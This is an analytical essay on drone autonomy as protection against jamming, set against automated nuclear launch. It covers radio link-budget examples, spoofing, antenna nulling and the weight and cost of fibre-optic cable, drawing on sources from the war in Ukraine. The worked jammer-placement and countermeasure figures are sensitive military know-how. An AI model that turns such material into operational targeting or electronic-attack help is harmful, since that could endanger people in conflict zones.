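# Autonomy in drone swarms: resistance to jamming, and how the risk differs from automating nuclear launch

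## The argument and the terms it uses

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A soldier some kilometres away still pilots most of the small drones over the front line in Ukraine, watching video from the drone's camera and steering by radio. Both armies work hard to break that connection, mostly by jamming, which means sending radio noise or a competing signal so that a receiver cannot recover the one it needs. Jamming is one branch of electronic warfare, the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to disrupt, deceive or damage an enemy's electronics.

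Engineers have two main ways to protect a drone from jamming. They can connect it to its operator with a thin glass cable, which radio noise does not affect, or they can give it autonomy, the ability to do a task such as navigating or following a target without a person steering it at the time. Autonomy is worrying because a drone that needs no pilot can, with some more software, also choose its own target. Nuclear weapons raise a similar worry on a far larger scale. Computers already help watch for missile attacks, and a government could in principle let them order a launch.

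### Two claims at the end of an article on nuclear threats

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz compare autonomy in drone swarms with the automation of nuclear launch. Schwartz studies international relations and emerging technology at Carnegie Mellon University. Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, is a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons in 2023.

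Nearly all of Schwartz and Horowitz's article is about whether a state such as Russia could make its nuclear threats more believable by handing the launch to a computer, which they tested by surveying British members of parliament and the British public. Their argument about drones, offered as a contrast, is in two sentences of the second-to-last paragraph. They write that more autonomy, "with appropriate safeguards", can make drones less susceptible to electronic warfare while avoiding the downsides of wired systems. They also write that conventionally armed drones have much less destructive power than nuclear weapons, so automating them carries much smaller risks than automating nuclear launch. They give no figures for either claim and do not specify the safeguards or the downsides of wires.

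Horowitz had made both points before, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He argued there that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. He generally opposed requiring a human "in the loop" but made an exception for nuclear weapons because of their "unique destructive power". In a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said one downside of the cable is that somebody can cut it. He also acknowledged that nobody can call an autonomous weapon back once it is on its way, a drawback the August article doesn't mention.

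The claim about jamming is modest. It says that autonomy reduces a weakness, not that it removes it, and it would fail only if autonomous drones turned out to depend on other outside signals that an enemy can attack just as easily, or if their drawbacks were as bad as the cable's. The claim about risk asks for more. Risk in the usual sense is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If *f* is how many serious failures to expect in a year and *D* is the damage each would do, the claim is that

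*f* (drones) × *D* (drones) is much smaller than *f* (nuclear) × *D* (nuclear).

Schwartz and Horowitz base their argument only on *D*. This is enough only if drones don't fail so much more often than nuclear launch systems that the total harm is as great, but they expect armed forces to buy millions of drones.

### The drones, and what makes a swarm

Two kinds of drone matter most here, and electronic warfare affects them differently. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot flies using its camera. In an interview for Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, the Ukrainian entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk put the price at 400 to 500 dollars, the range of many successful strikes at 30 to 40 kilometres and Ukraine's output at about four million in a year. Crews swap parts on the same airframe so that it can crash into a target,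 drop bombs, scout or relay radio signals, according to interviews for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) puts the usual number of people needed for one FPV hit at three to six, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides on the attack.

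A Shahed-type drone is a long-range, one-way attack drone of Iranian design, which Russia makes under the name Geran. It cruises at about 220 kilometres an hour. In its basic form it has no pilot. The crew load a route before launch, and the drone follows it using satellite navigation. Jamming a control link therefore has no effect on it, so defenders interfere with the satellite signal instead. Autonomy has to replace the pilot's steering in an FPV drone and the satellite position fix in a Shahed.

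A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and adjust to one another's actions. Size alone does not make a raid a swarm, though news reports often use the word for mass launches like Russia's. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The difference shows when defenders shoot one drone down. In a mass launch, the others continue along their own routes. Where one operator handles several drones, the operator notices the loss and sends another. In a swarm, the software on the remaining drones divides the lost drone's work among them without instruction from anyone.

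When CSIS interviewed Ukrainian developers, they had run only small experiments with swarming, and drones that communicate, decide and adapt together did not yet exist. Schwartz and Horowitz write about managing drones in very large numbers and do not use the word "swarming". But swarming matters to the claim about jamming, because drones that coordinate have to exchange messages, usually by radio. A swarm can therefore bring back the kind of radio link that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary.

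### Autonomy, one function at a time

It is more useful to ask which task a drone's software does than whether the drone is autonomous. Azhnyuk divides autonomy into five levels, modeled on those used for self-driving cars. His company, The Fourth Law, sells autonomy modules to drone makers, so he has an interest in how well people think they work.

| Level | What the software does | What a person does if the drone has this function alone |
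|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | Steers over the last stretch, about 500 metres, to a target the pilot has locked on | Flies the drone there, finds the target and picks it |
| 2. Bombing | Delivers the bomb | Flies the drone and picks the target |
| 3. Target detection and engagement decision | Finds a target and decides to attack it | Flies the drone to the area |
| 4. Navigation | Finds the way | Picks the target, over a video link or before launch |
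| 5. Take-off and landing | Gets the drone into the air and back down | Everything in between |

Azhnyuk treats swarming as separate from the five levels, so a drone at any level might or might not fly in a swarm.

Despite the numbering, a drone can have a level-four function without having the level-three one. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms build separate modules for separate functions and fit them to whatever drone is available. The levels are also not ordered by moral weight. Automatic landing, which worries few people, is at level five, while the decision to attack is at level three.

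The United States uses that decision to separate autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". A weapon that an operator can supervise and stop still counts as autonomous if it could do so without that operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the Department expressly puts terminal guidance in this class.

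A drone might fly 30 kilometres on its own without satellite navigation, send back a picture on arrival, wait until a soldier marks a truck, and then steer itself into the truck. It has levels one and four, but under the US definition it is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person picked the truck. If a pilot instead flies a drone by hand to a wood and then switches on software that attacks any vehicle it detects, that drone is an autonomous weapon system, even though a person did nearly all the flying.

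The first of these drones also shows how the two claims are connected. It needs a working link when the operator chooses a target. If jamming covers the target area, the operator can lock on from farther away, before the signal fades, or choose the target before launch and hope it doesn't move. Otherwise, the software has to choose. Drones can therefore get much of their protection against jamming while people still pick the targets, but protection where jamming is heaviest may require giving up the human decision that makes the lower levels of autonomy look safe.

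Choosing targets before launch also causes problems. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) considers a swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The rule doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, or who is responsible for a mistake if it does.

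The category also depends on how an army chooses to use a weapon. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but Just Security reports that its crews have had to approve each attack. Reports on Russia's V2U drone are inconsistent. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and attack targets with no operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, calls the V2U the closest anyone has come to complete autonomy on the drone itself and says nobody has yet fielded such autonomy, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Azhnyuk maintains that full autonomy is arriving now, and that a human always makes a decision at some point, as gunners do when they fire a shell they cannot control in flight.

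US policy comes close to that view. Horowitz points out that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. A commander who authorises an attack and a soldier who launches the weapon can supply that judgment beforehand. The directive also gives the best available idea of what "appropriate safeguards" might mean. It calls for realistic tests against enemies who adapt, controls that operators can understand and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon must also keep its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek the operator's input, and a jammed drone can only break off.

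These definitions may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new text appears to be public as of early December. CSIS wants the update to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once as well as the drones themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks on these weapons have no agreed definition, so other countries need not follow the American wording.

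### Machines that warn, advise or launch

Nuclear automation means handing steps of nuclear warning, decision or launch to machines. A warning system collects signals from radars and satellites and reports a possible attack. An advisory system uses such reports to suggest what a commander might do. A launch system fires the weapons without anyone deciding to at that moment. Only this last kind is automated nuclear launch, which Schwartz and Horowitz compare with drones.

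Dead Hand, a Soviet system also known as Perimeter, shows why the steps need separate names. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it watched for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official on duty. This automated much of the decision but left the last step to a person. In the scenario the two researchers gave their British respondents, the imagined Russian system would attack by itself once its sensors detected that NATO had intervened.

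The middle step complicates the comparison. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer more than its record deserves, can reduce an official's approval of a machine's advice to little more than a formality. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries less about a rogue drone swarm than about senior leaders who rely too much on AI tools. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which he quotes, seems to account for this risk, since it commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

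Autonomous drones and automated launch systems also differ in which decision people leave to the machine. A soldier who launches an autonomous drone has already decided to attack, in an ongoing war, and leaves the drone to select which tank or truck to hit. A government that switches on an automated launch system may have fixed the targets long before, and leaves the system to determine whether a nuclear war begins. Switching the system on is also a human decision, but the machine may act on it months or years later, in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Schwartz and Horowitz base their contrast on destructive power, and this difference would strengthen it.

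Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim about jamming. Radio theory can be used to work out which signals a jammer can reach and which of them a given autonomous function makes unnecessary. The weight, range and fragility of fibre-optic cable determine how well autonomy must perform to be the better choice. Controlled tests measure how well drones navigate and aim without outside signals, and how groups of them hold together under jamming and spoofing (false signals that a receiver accepts as real). Combat in Ukraine shows how drones perform against an enemy who adapts. The evidence on the claim about risk includes accidents with automated conventional weapons, nuclear false alarms, the British survey and estimates of the harm on each side of the comparison. Attacks such as Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small drones struck air bases deep inside Russia that housed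 long-range bombers, are also relevant, because the size of a drone's warhead may be a poor guide to the danger when the target is part of a nuclear force.

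## Radio theory: what a jammer attacks and what autonomy removes

A drone may depend on four kinds of radio signal: commands from its pilot, the video and flight data it sends back, position signals from satellites, and messages from other drones in its group. Jamming noise only has an effect at a receiver, so whether a jammer can cut one of these signals depends mostly on where the receiver is. The drone receives commands and satellite signals, but video goes to the pilot's ground station, which may be ten kilometres behind the drone.

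### How each signal fails

According to *Propagation Measurements and Modeling for Low Altitude UAVs* (2025), a commercial drone needs links with the ground for control, flight data and payload, though some designs combine the first two. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that small drones commonly use frequencies around 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz and that most find their position by GPS alone.

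A drone that loses its commands may hover, land, fly home or carry on, depending on its software. Jamming the video stops the pilot from steering once the drone is out of sight. Jamming the satellite signal makes the drone drift and stops it from flying home, according to experiments collected in *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security. An automatic return home therefore gives little protection against a defender who jams both the commands and the satellite signal.

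Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret describes how his unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

Secret explains jamming by comparing the drone's signal to a song. A defender can drown it out with a bigger loudspeaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the two voices. Spoofing instead sends the receiver a clear but false message. For a time Secret's unit could pose as the Russian operator and tell a drone to reconnect. The drone would disconnect from its real controller, fail to find a new one and fall to the ground.

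Satellite spoofing makes a drone calculate the wrong position and steer off course while its instruments show nothing wrong. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, also describe replay attacks, in which the enemy records a genuine message and sends it again later. Encryption and authentication can stop false commands but not noise, and many drones lack these protections. Sharifi and colleagues note that MAVLink, a widely used language for drone commands, sends its messages in plain text, and civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted.

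### Why the jammer's position matters so much

Radio power thins out as it spreads, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of it. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, uses this to compare the signal a receiver wants with the noise a jammer sends it. If the transmitter and the jammer have equal antennas, and the receiver hears equally well in both directions, the details of the receiver cancel out. The jamming-to-signal ratio in free space is then

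J/S = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

with both distances measured to the receiver. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means a factor of ten.

Suppose a pilot's transmitter sends 1 watt from 10 km away, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power, and being ten times closer strengthens its signal by another factor of 10², or 100. Its noise therefore arrives 1,000 times (30 dB) stronger than the commands. The two would arrive equally strong if the jammer were about 32 km from the drone.

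A receiver can work even when the noise is stronger than the signal. In one of the Academy's exercises, a missile's radio keeps working until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the guidance signal. Against a better receiver that tolerates jamming 100 times as strong as the signal (20 dB), the same 10-watt jammer succeeds only within about 3.2 km.

Distance still favours a defender who puts the jammer beside the drone's target, because the drone moves away from the pilot's transmitter and closer to the jammer as it flies. If the target is 10 km from the pilot and the receiver tolerates 20 dB, the drone loses its commands about 2.4 km short. The defender only needs to know which trucks or trenches the enemy is likely to attack, not the pilot's location or the drone's route.

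The terminal guidance Azhnyuk described covers roughly the last 500 metres. At that distance from the jammer in the example, the noise is about 3,600 times stronger than the commands, or nearly 36 dB. If the receiver tolerates only 20 dB, the pilot loses control almost two kilometres earlier, when the drone is still too far away for the software to lock on. Terminal guidance therefore defeats a weak jammer at the target, but it defeats a strong one only if the software can lock on from much farther away or the radio link is much more resistant to jamming.

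The video link is harder to jam from the target. The pilot's receiver is about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so the defender gains no advantage from distance, and in the example the noise is only about ten times as strong as the video signal. Video tolerates less noise than commands because it carries far more data, but a jammer meant to cut it still works best near the pilot.

Satellite navigation is the weakest of the signals because the transmitters are about 20,000 km away. Even if a satellite's focused beam is equivalent to 500 watts in the drone's direction, the signal from a 10-watt jammer 10 km from the drone arrives about 80,000 times (49 dB) stronger. One jammer can therefore disturb satellite navigation over a whole district, while a pilot with a nearby transmitter might keep control of the drone against the same jamming power.

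### Where the Earth gets in the way

At the frequencies small drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a link also needs a clear path. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the greatest distance over smooth ground as

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. The constant allows for the slight downward bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. Without that bending it would be 3.57.

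A ground antenna 10 metres high reaches a drone flying at 100 metres out to about 54 km. If the drone descends to 2 metres, the limit falls to about 19 km. Many FPV strikes happen farther away than that. To stay within reach of that antenna, the drone must fly above roughly 17 metres at 30 km and roughly 43 metres at 40 km. A drone that dives on a vehicle at those distances drops below the radio horizon before it hits, even without jamming.

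Real terrain weakens the control signal more than smooth ground does. According to *Propagation Measurements and Modeling for Low Altitude UAVs*, low-flying drones often have no line of sight to their control station, and the signal then reaches them only by bending around obstacles or bouncing off them. Trees and buildings weaken it further. A wood or a low hill can block the line of sight between a drone and its pilot while a jammer at the target still has a clear one.

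The free-space formula also understates the advantage of a closer jammer when antennas are low. The reflection from the ground then partly cancels the direct wave, and power can fall with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. With the same transmitter 10 km away and the same jammer 1 km away, the noise would be 100,000 times stronger than the commands instead of 1,000 times.

Terminal guidance is therefore useful even where the enemy has no jammers. This supports the claim that autonomy makes drones more reliable, but part of the gain is unrelated to electronic warfare. Combat figures that compare guided with unguided drones will usually combine that part with the gain from resisting jamming.

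### Ways to keep the radio working

An operator can transmit more power, but cancelling the 30 dB in the example would take a 1,000-watt transmitter, which would also be much easier for the enemy to locate. The drone has only a small battery to power its video transmission. Most countermeasures are instead designed to make the jammer waste its power.

A radio can resist jamming by frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in an order the enemy doesn't know. SINCGARS, a US Army radio, hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 megahertz. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* describes several ways to jam radar that also apply to control links. Spot jamming puts all the jammer's power on one channel and misses a radio that hops away. Barrage jamming covers the whole band at once, but a jammer that covers ten channels puts only about a tenth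 of its power into each. Swept jamming moves a strong, narrow signal across the band, so it hits each channel only part of the time.

Tenfold dilution would reduce the ratio in the example from 1,000 to 100, the most the 20 dB receiver can tolerate. The defender could restore the original ratio with a 100-watt jammer, which a vehicle or fixed post could easily power. Newer jammers need less power. Sharifi and colleagues describe reactive jammers, which transmit only when they detect a signal, and adaptive jammers, which track hopping patterns. They still rate hopping as highly suitable for small drones because it adds little weight.

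A related method, direct-sequence spreading, mixes the message with a fast code, which spreads it over a wide band. The receiver uses the same code to recover the message. The jammer's noise doesn't match the code, so this step spreads the noise out. GPS uses this method, and its faint satellite signals would be even easier to jam without it.

Operators can also use a directional antenna, which strengthens the signal sent and improves reception, according to JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022). An antenna that concentrates power tenfold towards the drone would again lower the ratio from 1,000 to 100. However, it has to stay pointed at a moving aircraft, and the defender may use a directional antenna too.

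A relay shortens the radio path to the attacking drone. If a second drone follows 2 km behind and passes the commands on, the link in the example survives until the attacker is about 600 metres from the jammer, instead of 2.4 km. The relay can also fly high, which solves much of the horizon problem. According to RBC-Ukraine, Russia already relays radio signals to Shaheds through Gerberas, cheap drones that also serve as decoys. But a relay adds a link that the enemy can attack.

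The main defence for satellite navigation is a null-steering antenna, or controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA). The drone's electronics combine the outputs of an array of small elements so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out. This works especially well for satellite navigation because the satellites are overhead and most jammers are on the ground. In theory an array can cancel one fewer jammer than it has elements, though Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, put the limit for a four-element antenna at four jamming sources in an interview with Hvylya (*Russia upgrades Shahed drones with mesh tech to beat Ukrainian EW*).

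Russia has added antenna elements quickly. Its drones moved from four to 16, and in September 2026 Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that 20-element antennas were due that month. By the end of the month, Beskrestnov had published photographs of a 32-element antenna from a Geran drone. Russian drones had previously carried no more than 16 elements, according to The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 modules of its Kometa navigation system, so the new antennas are probably more than a few prototypes.

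If a defender needs about as many jammers as the antenna has elements, going from 16 to 32 elements doubles the number of jammers. That fits the estimate from intelligence officials and experts in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. But antennas with more elements are larger and more expensive, and Sharifi and colleagues consider antenna arrays unsuitable for small drones. In practice, a 400-dollar FPV drone cannot carry the kind of array a Shahed can.

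Schwartz and Horowitz compare autonomy only with wires, but a better radio is a third option, whose value depends on the drone. For a Shahed on a fixed route, a large antenna can keep the satellite position accurate, and autonomous navigation may not match that accuracy. FPV crews can use frequency hopping, relays and directional ground antennas, but these help less as the drone nears the jammer. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for FPV drones, especially in their last few kilometres. Even a good radio link may not stay good for long, as the analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk: "Any advantage you get is temporary."

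### Doing without the signal

A jammer affects a drone only through a receiver the drone is using. If autonomous software removes the need for a signal, the ratio of noise to signal and the jammer's power no longer matter. A drone that sends nothing also doesn't trigger reactive jammers, and listeners have no transmission to locate it by.

UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reported on 2 December 2026 that Kyiv has two electronic-warfare "domes", one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president, said that Shaheds with autonomous guidance still get through both, but that Russia is now hitting the city practically "at random". He gave no hit rates, so we can't tell from his remark how much accuracy the drones lost. It suggests that jamming can keep a drone from its intended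 target without keeping it away from the city, and a random hit may be no better for residents.

No single function makes a drone independent of every signal. The table uses Azhnyuk's five functions and adds three other kinds of automation that are relevant to jamming.

| Autonomous function | Signal it makes unnecessary | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Commands and video after the pilot has locked on | Both links until lock-on; the camera's view of the target |
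| Bombing | The command to release the bomb | Steering commands and video on the way there |
| Target detection and engagement decision | Video for finding the target, and the command to attack it | Whatever brings the drone to the area; the camera, which decoys or smoke can fool |
| Navigation without satellites | Satellite signals, and steering commands on the way | The link for choosing a target, if a person still does so; the camera or other sensors that replace the satellites |
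| Take-off and landing | Commands at the start and end of the flight | Every signal used in between |
| Following a loaded route by satellite (the basic Shahed) | Commands and video | Satellite signals |
| Automatic return after losing the link | Commands on the way back | Satellite signals; the enemy can also trigger the return on purpose |
| Coordination within a swarm | Separate commands to each drone | Messages between the drones, which the swarm now needs |

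Several methods in the table replace one dependence with another. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some Gerans compare the ground below with stored images, so they need satellites less but have to see the ground. A cable removes the command and video links from the air but leaves the pilot in charge. A microwave weapon that burns out the electronics can stop even a drone that uses no radio.

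False satellite signals can still mislead a drone that is able to navigate without them if its software keeps using them. Many designs will use satellite positions when they seem good and switch to cameras when they don't. Noise triggers the switch, but a convincing false position may not, in which case the drone follows it. Yang and colleagues consider deception a more severe problem than noise for autonomous and semi-autonomous drones because it corrupts the commands and data they use to make decisions. A drone can catch large errors by comparing the satellite position with its own estimate, so an enemy may try to introduce small errors gradually.

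Autonomy can also help when a person keeps the decision to attack, because it reduces what the link has to carry. An FPV drone flown by hand needs a constant stream of commands, while one that flies itself may need only a single approval message. When a radio sends fewer bits per second over the same bandwidth, it can spread each one more widely and tolerate more noise. Cutting the data rate to a tenth adds about 10 dB of tolerance. In the earlier example, that would move the point where the drone loses its link from 2.4 km to about 900 metres from the target.

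The drone sends the picture the operator needs before approving a target to a receiver far from the jammer, and a still image can replace continuous video. A link too weak for flying by hand may still carry that image and the operator's approval, so there may be an option between a jammed drone and one that picks its own targets. The horizon also limits this arrangement, because the approval has to reach the drone before it goes low behind trees or hills. After that, the software must keep tracking the target the person chose, even if the target moves or something else drives into view.

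## Fibre-optic control: the wired answer to jamming and its limits

A fibre-optic drone is an ordinary FPV drone with a cable in place of its radio. It carries a spool of bare glass fibre, about as thick as a human hair, which unwinds as the drone flies and stays where it falls. A converter on the drone turns the camera's picture into pulses of light, and the pilot's commands travel the other way along the same strand. The receivers at both ends respond to light inside the glass, so radio noise has no effect on them.

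The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* lists fast video with little delay among the advantages of fibre-optic control. Neither the drone nor the pilot transmits a radio signal for an enemy to locate, and the radio waves from the drone's electronics are so weak that they are hard to detect. The light follows the fibre behind hills and below the radio horizon, so the pilot keeps a clear picture through the final dive.

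### How the cable spread

A few fibre-optic drones appeared as early as 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped*, but active use began in 2024. By August of that year, Russian forces were flying a model named Prince Vandal of Novgorod. Ukrainian teams had introduced many of the war's most effective drones, but the Kyiv Independent notes that the Russians were first with this type.

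Russian forces used the new fibre-optic drones most heavily in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had seized in summer 2024. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the drones contributed to an unusual loss ratio there. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers, and withdrew in March 2025. Some of the evidence comes from strike videos published by Russian war bloggers. The videos show where the drones were used, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate because bloggers have little reason to post misses.

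Ukraine then increased its supply quickly. *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports, citing the defence ministry, that the army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the state procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. In January, however, *Drone shortages and severed links* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reported that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front, and that Ukraine's commander-in-chief described the country as still "catching up".

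### Weight, range and explosive

The largest downside of a cable is its weight. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that an empty spool weighs about 0.8 kg and that every 10 km of fibre adds about another kilogram. For a cable of *L* kilometres, the added load in kilograms is then roughly

0.8 + 0.1 × *L*

A 20 km cable weighs 2.8 kg, which Azhnyuk rounds to three. A drone with 15-inch propellers, larger than the usual 10-inch FPV, can then carry only one or two kilograms of explosive. Its total capacity for cable and explosive must therefore be about 3.8 to 4.8 kg, and subtracting the cable's weight at other distances gives the explosive it can carry. The last two columns show the cost of the fibre alone at the price per kilometre before 2026 and at the price a Ukrainian drone maker quoted after the rise.

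| Cable length | Weight of spool and fibre | Explosive the same drone can carry | Fibre at $4 per km | Fibre at $20 per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1.8 kg | 2 to 3 kg | $40 | $200 |
| 20 km | 2.8 kg | 1 to 2 kg | $80 | $400 |
| 30 km | 3.8 kg | 0 to 1 kg | $120 | $600 |

By this estimate, a drone has no capacity left for explosive once the cable reaches somewhere between 30 and 40 km, which fits Azhnyuk's remark that 30 km is "probably max" and 40 km very problematic. The estimate is rough because it ignores the bigger battery a longer flight needs and the weight the drone loses as it lays cable, which is 2 kg of glass over 20 km. The cable has to cover the whole route, including any detour around a wood.

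Crews do fly farther. Ukrainska Pravda puts the typical range at 15 to 25 km, but an officer in the National Guard's Khartiia unit said its crews were learning to work at 40 to 50 km. Russia's Prince Vandal can reach 40 km, and an expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) said cables of 50 km had been recorded. Such flights need a larger drone, a smaller warhead or lighter fibre than Azhnyuk assumed. Some Ukrainian firms are working on lighter spools, and similar spools without a frame have appeared in China. By the formula above, removing the whole 0.8 kg would add 8 km of range or allow 0.8 kg more explosive.

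Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones, told CEPA for *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* that the spool also makes the drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to stop with short-range firearms and physical barriers. Azhnyuk adds that it can't turn as fast. The computer that runs terminal guidance adds weight too, but the same amount at 5 km as at 30 km, so autonomy's advantage over cable grows with distance.

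### The price of glass

Azhnyuk said that the price of fibre rose from $4 to $32 per kilometre within a few months in early 2026 because AI data centres were buying up the same product. He sells the main alternative to cable, so the figure needs checking. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4 or $5 to $20, and sometimes $30. It quotes the drone maker Oleksiy Babenko, who put the fibre for a 35 km coil at $700. Babenko's company uses Azhnyuk's autonomy modules, so he is not wholly independent either.

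Other reports have no such connection. Zvezda's *FT* (2026), a Russian military television summary of a Financial Times article, says the price has risen from about $4 to $30 since the spring. Ukraine's defence ministry said only that prices had risen two to six times. The lowest figures are in 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), which puts Chinese fibre at $2.33 per kilometre in 2025 and $5.83 in 2026. But the same article quotes a Ukrainian soldier, Dimko Zhluktenko, who used to pay $300 for a 50 km spool and now pays $2,500, a rise from $6 to $50 per kilometre.

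The gap probably arises because small buyers pay more for a wound spool than a factory charges for plain fibre. The Financial Times reports that Ukrainian purchases go through hundreds of separate companies and middlemen. Azhnyuk's $32 is therefore towards the top of the range for drone makers but believable, and nobody disputes that the price rose steeply.

Data centres are only part of the cause, because armies have also become huge buyers. Militarnyi reports that Russia alone used nearly 60 million km in 2025, about a tenth of world production, while 404 Media estimates 50 to 60 million km for Russia and Ukraine together. The Financial Times expected demand from drone makers to rise 155% to 146 million km by the end of 2026. That implies about 57 million km for all drone makers in 2025, which fits 404 Media's estimate better. Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and its drones knocked out Russia's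 only plant in the spring of 2025, so both sides depend on China. The American Ceramic Society reports that the big Chinese makers have orders into early 2027 and that new plants usually take 18 to 24 months to build.

Since the price rise, fibre is no longer clearly cheaper than autonomy as protection against jamming at the usual ranges. A 20 km length used to cost about $80, while Azhnyuk puts the parts for a fully autonomous system in the hundreds of dollars. At $20 per kilometre, the same length costs $400, about as much as a whole radio-controlled FPV drone. Satellite internet has also become a rival. By Babenko's figures, a Starlink terminal costs less than a 35 km coil, and jammers on the ground have little effect on it because its antenna points at satellites overhead.

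### Breaking, cutting and finding the cable

Many cables fail because of manufacturing defects. A manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that a kink, an uneven layer or a winding that is too tight ruins the spool, and most of Ukraine's winding machines are homemade. One crew commander's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Fibre that fails to unwind properly in flight was still a common complaint in January.

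An enemy can also attack the cable directly. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) refers to Russian soldiers who brought down a Ukrainian drone with scissors. From September 2025, military bloggers on both sides described a 150-metre fence of rotating barbed wire, meant to catch and snap fibre lying on the ground. Such a fence protects one stretch of ground, whereas a jammer covers every direction at once.

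Finding the drone or its cable is harder. The U.S. Army assesses that current methods require physical access to the cable and have not been very successful. Engineers are testing microphones and optical sensors to detect the drone itself, and lasers to blind its camera. The cable leaves a trail back towards the crew, but picking out one fresh strand among thousands of old ones is probably difficult. So many drones now fly this way that Oleksandr Pivnenko, commander of Ukraine's National Guard, compared the fibre over the front line to a spider's web in Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*.

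### One pilot for each cable

A fibre-optic cable protects the link between pilot and drone but does not reduce the pilot's work. Someone still has to fly the whole route, find the target and steer into it, so a fibre-optic attack needs roughly the same three to six people that CSIS counted for an ordinary FPV hit. It may take them longer, since one Ukrainian soldier told CEPA that the drawback was preparation time. Operators also had to carry three to five different control stations, because each manufacturer had designed its own, until the ministry introduced a universal one. Azhnyuk distinguishes AI, which replaces the person, from fibre, which makes the link more resilient.

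He also points out that they can work together, with AI controlling hundreds of fibre-optic drones in place of a hundred pilots. Such products are starting to appear. In September 2026 the Ukrainian maker 3DTech presented Hydra, a system for controlling a group of fibre-optic drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026).

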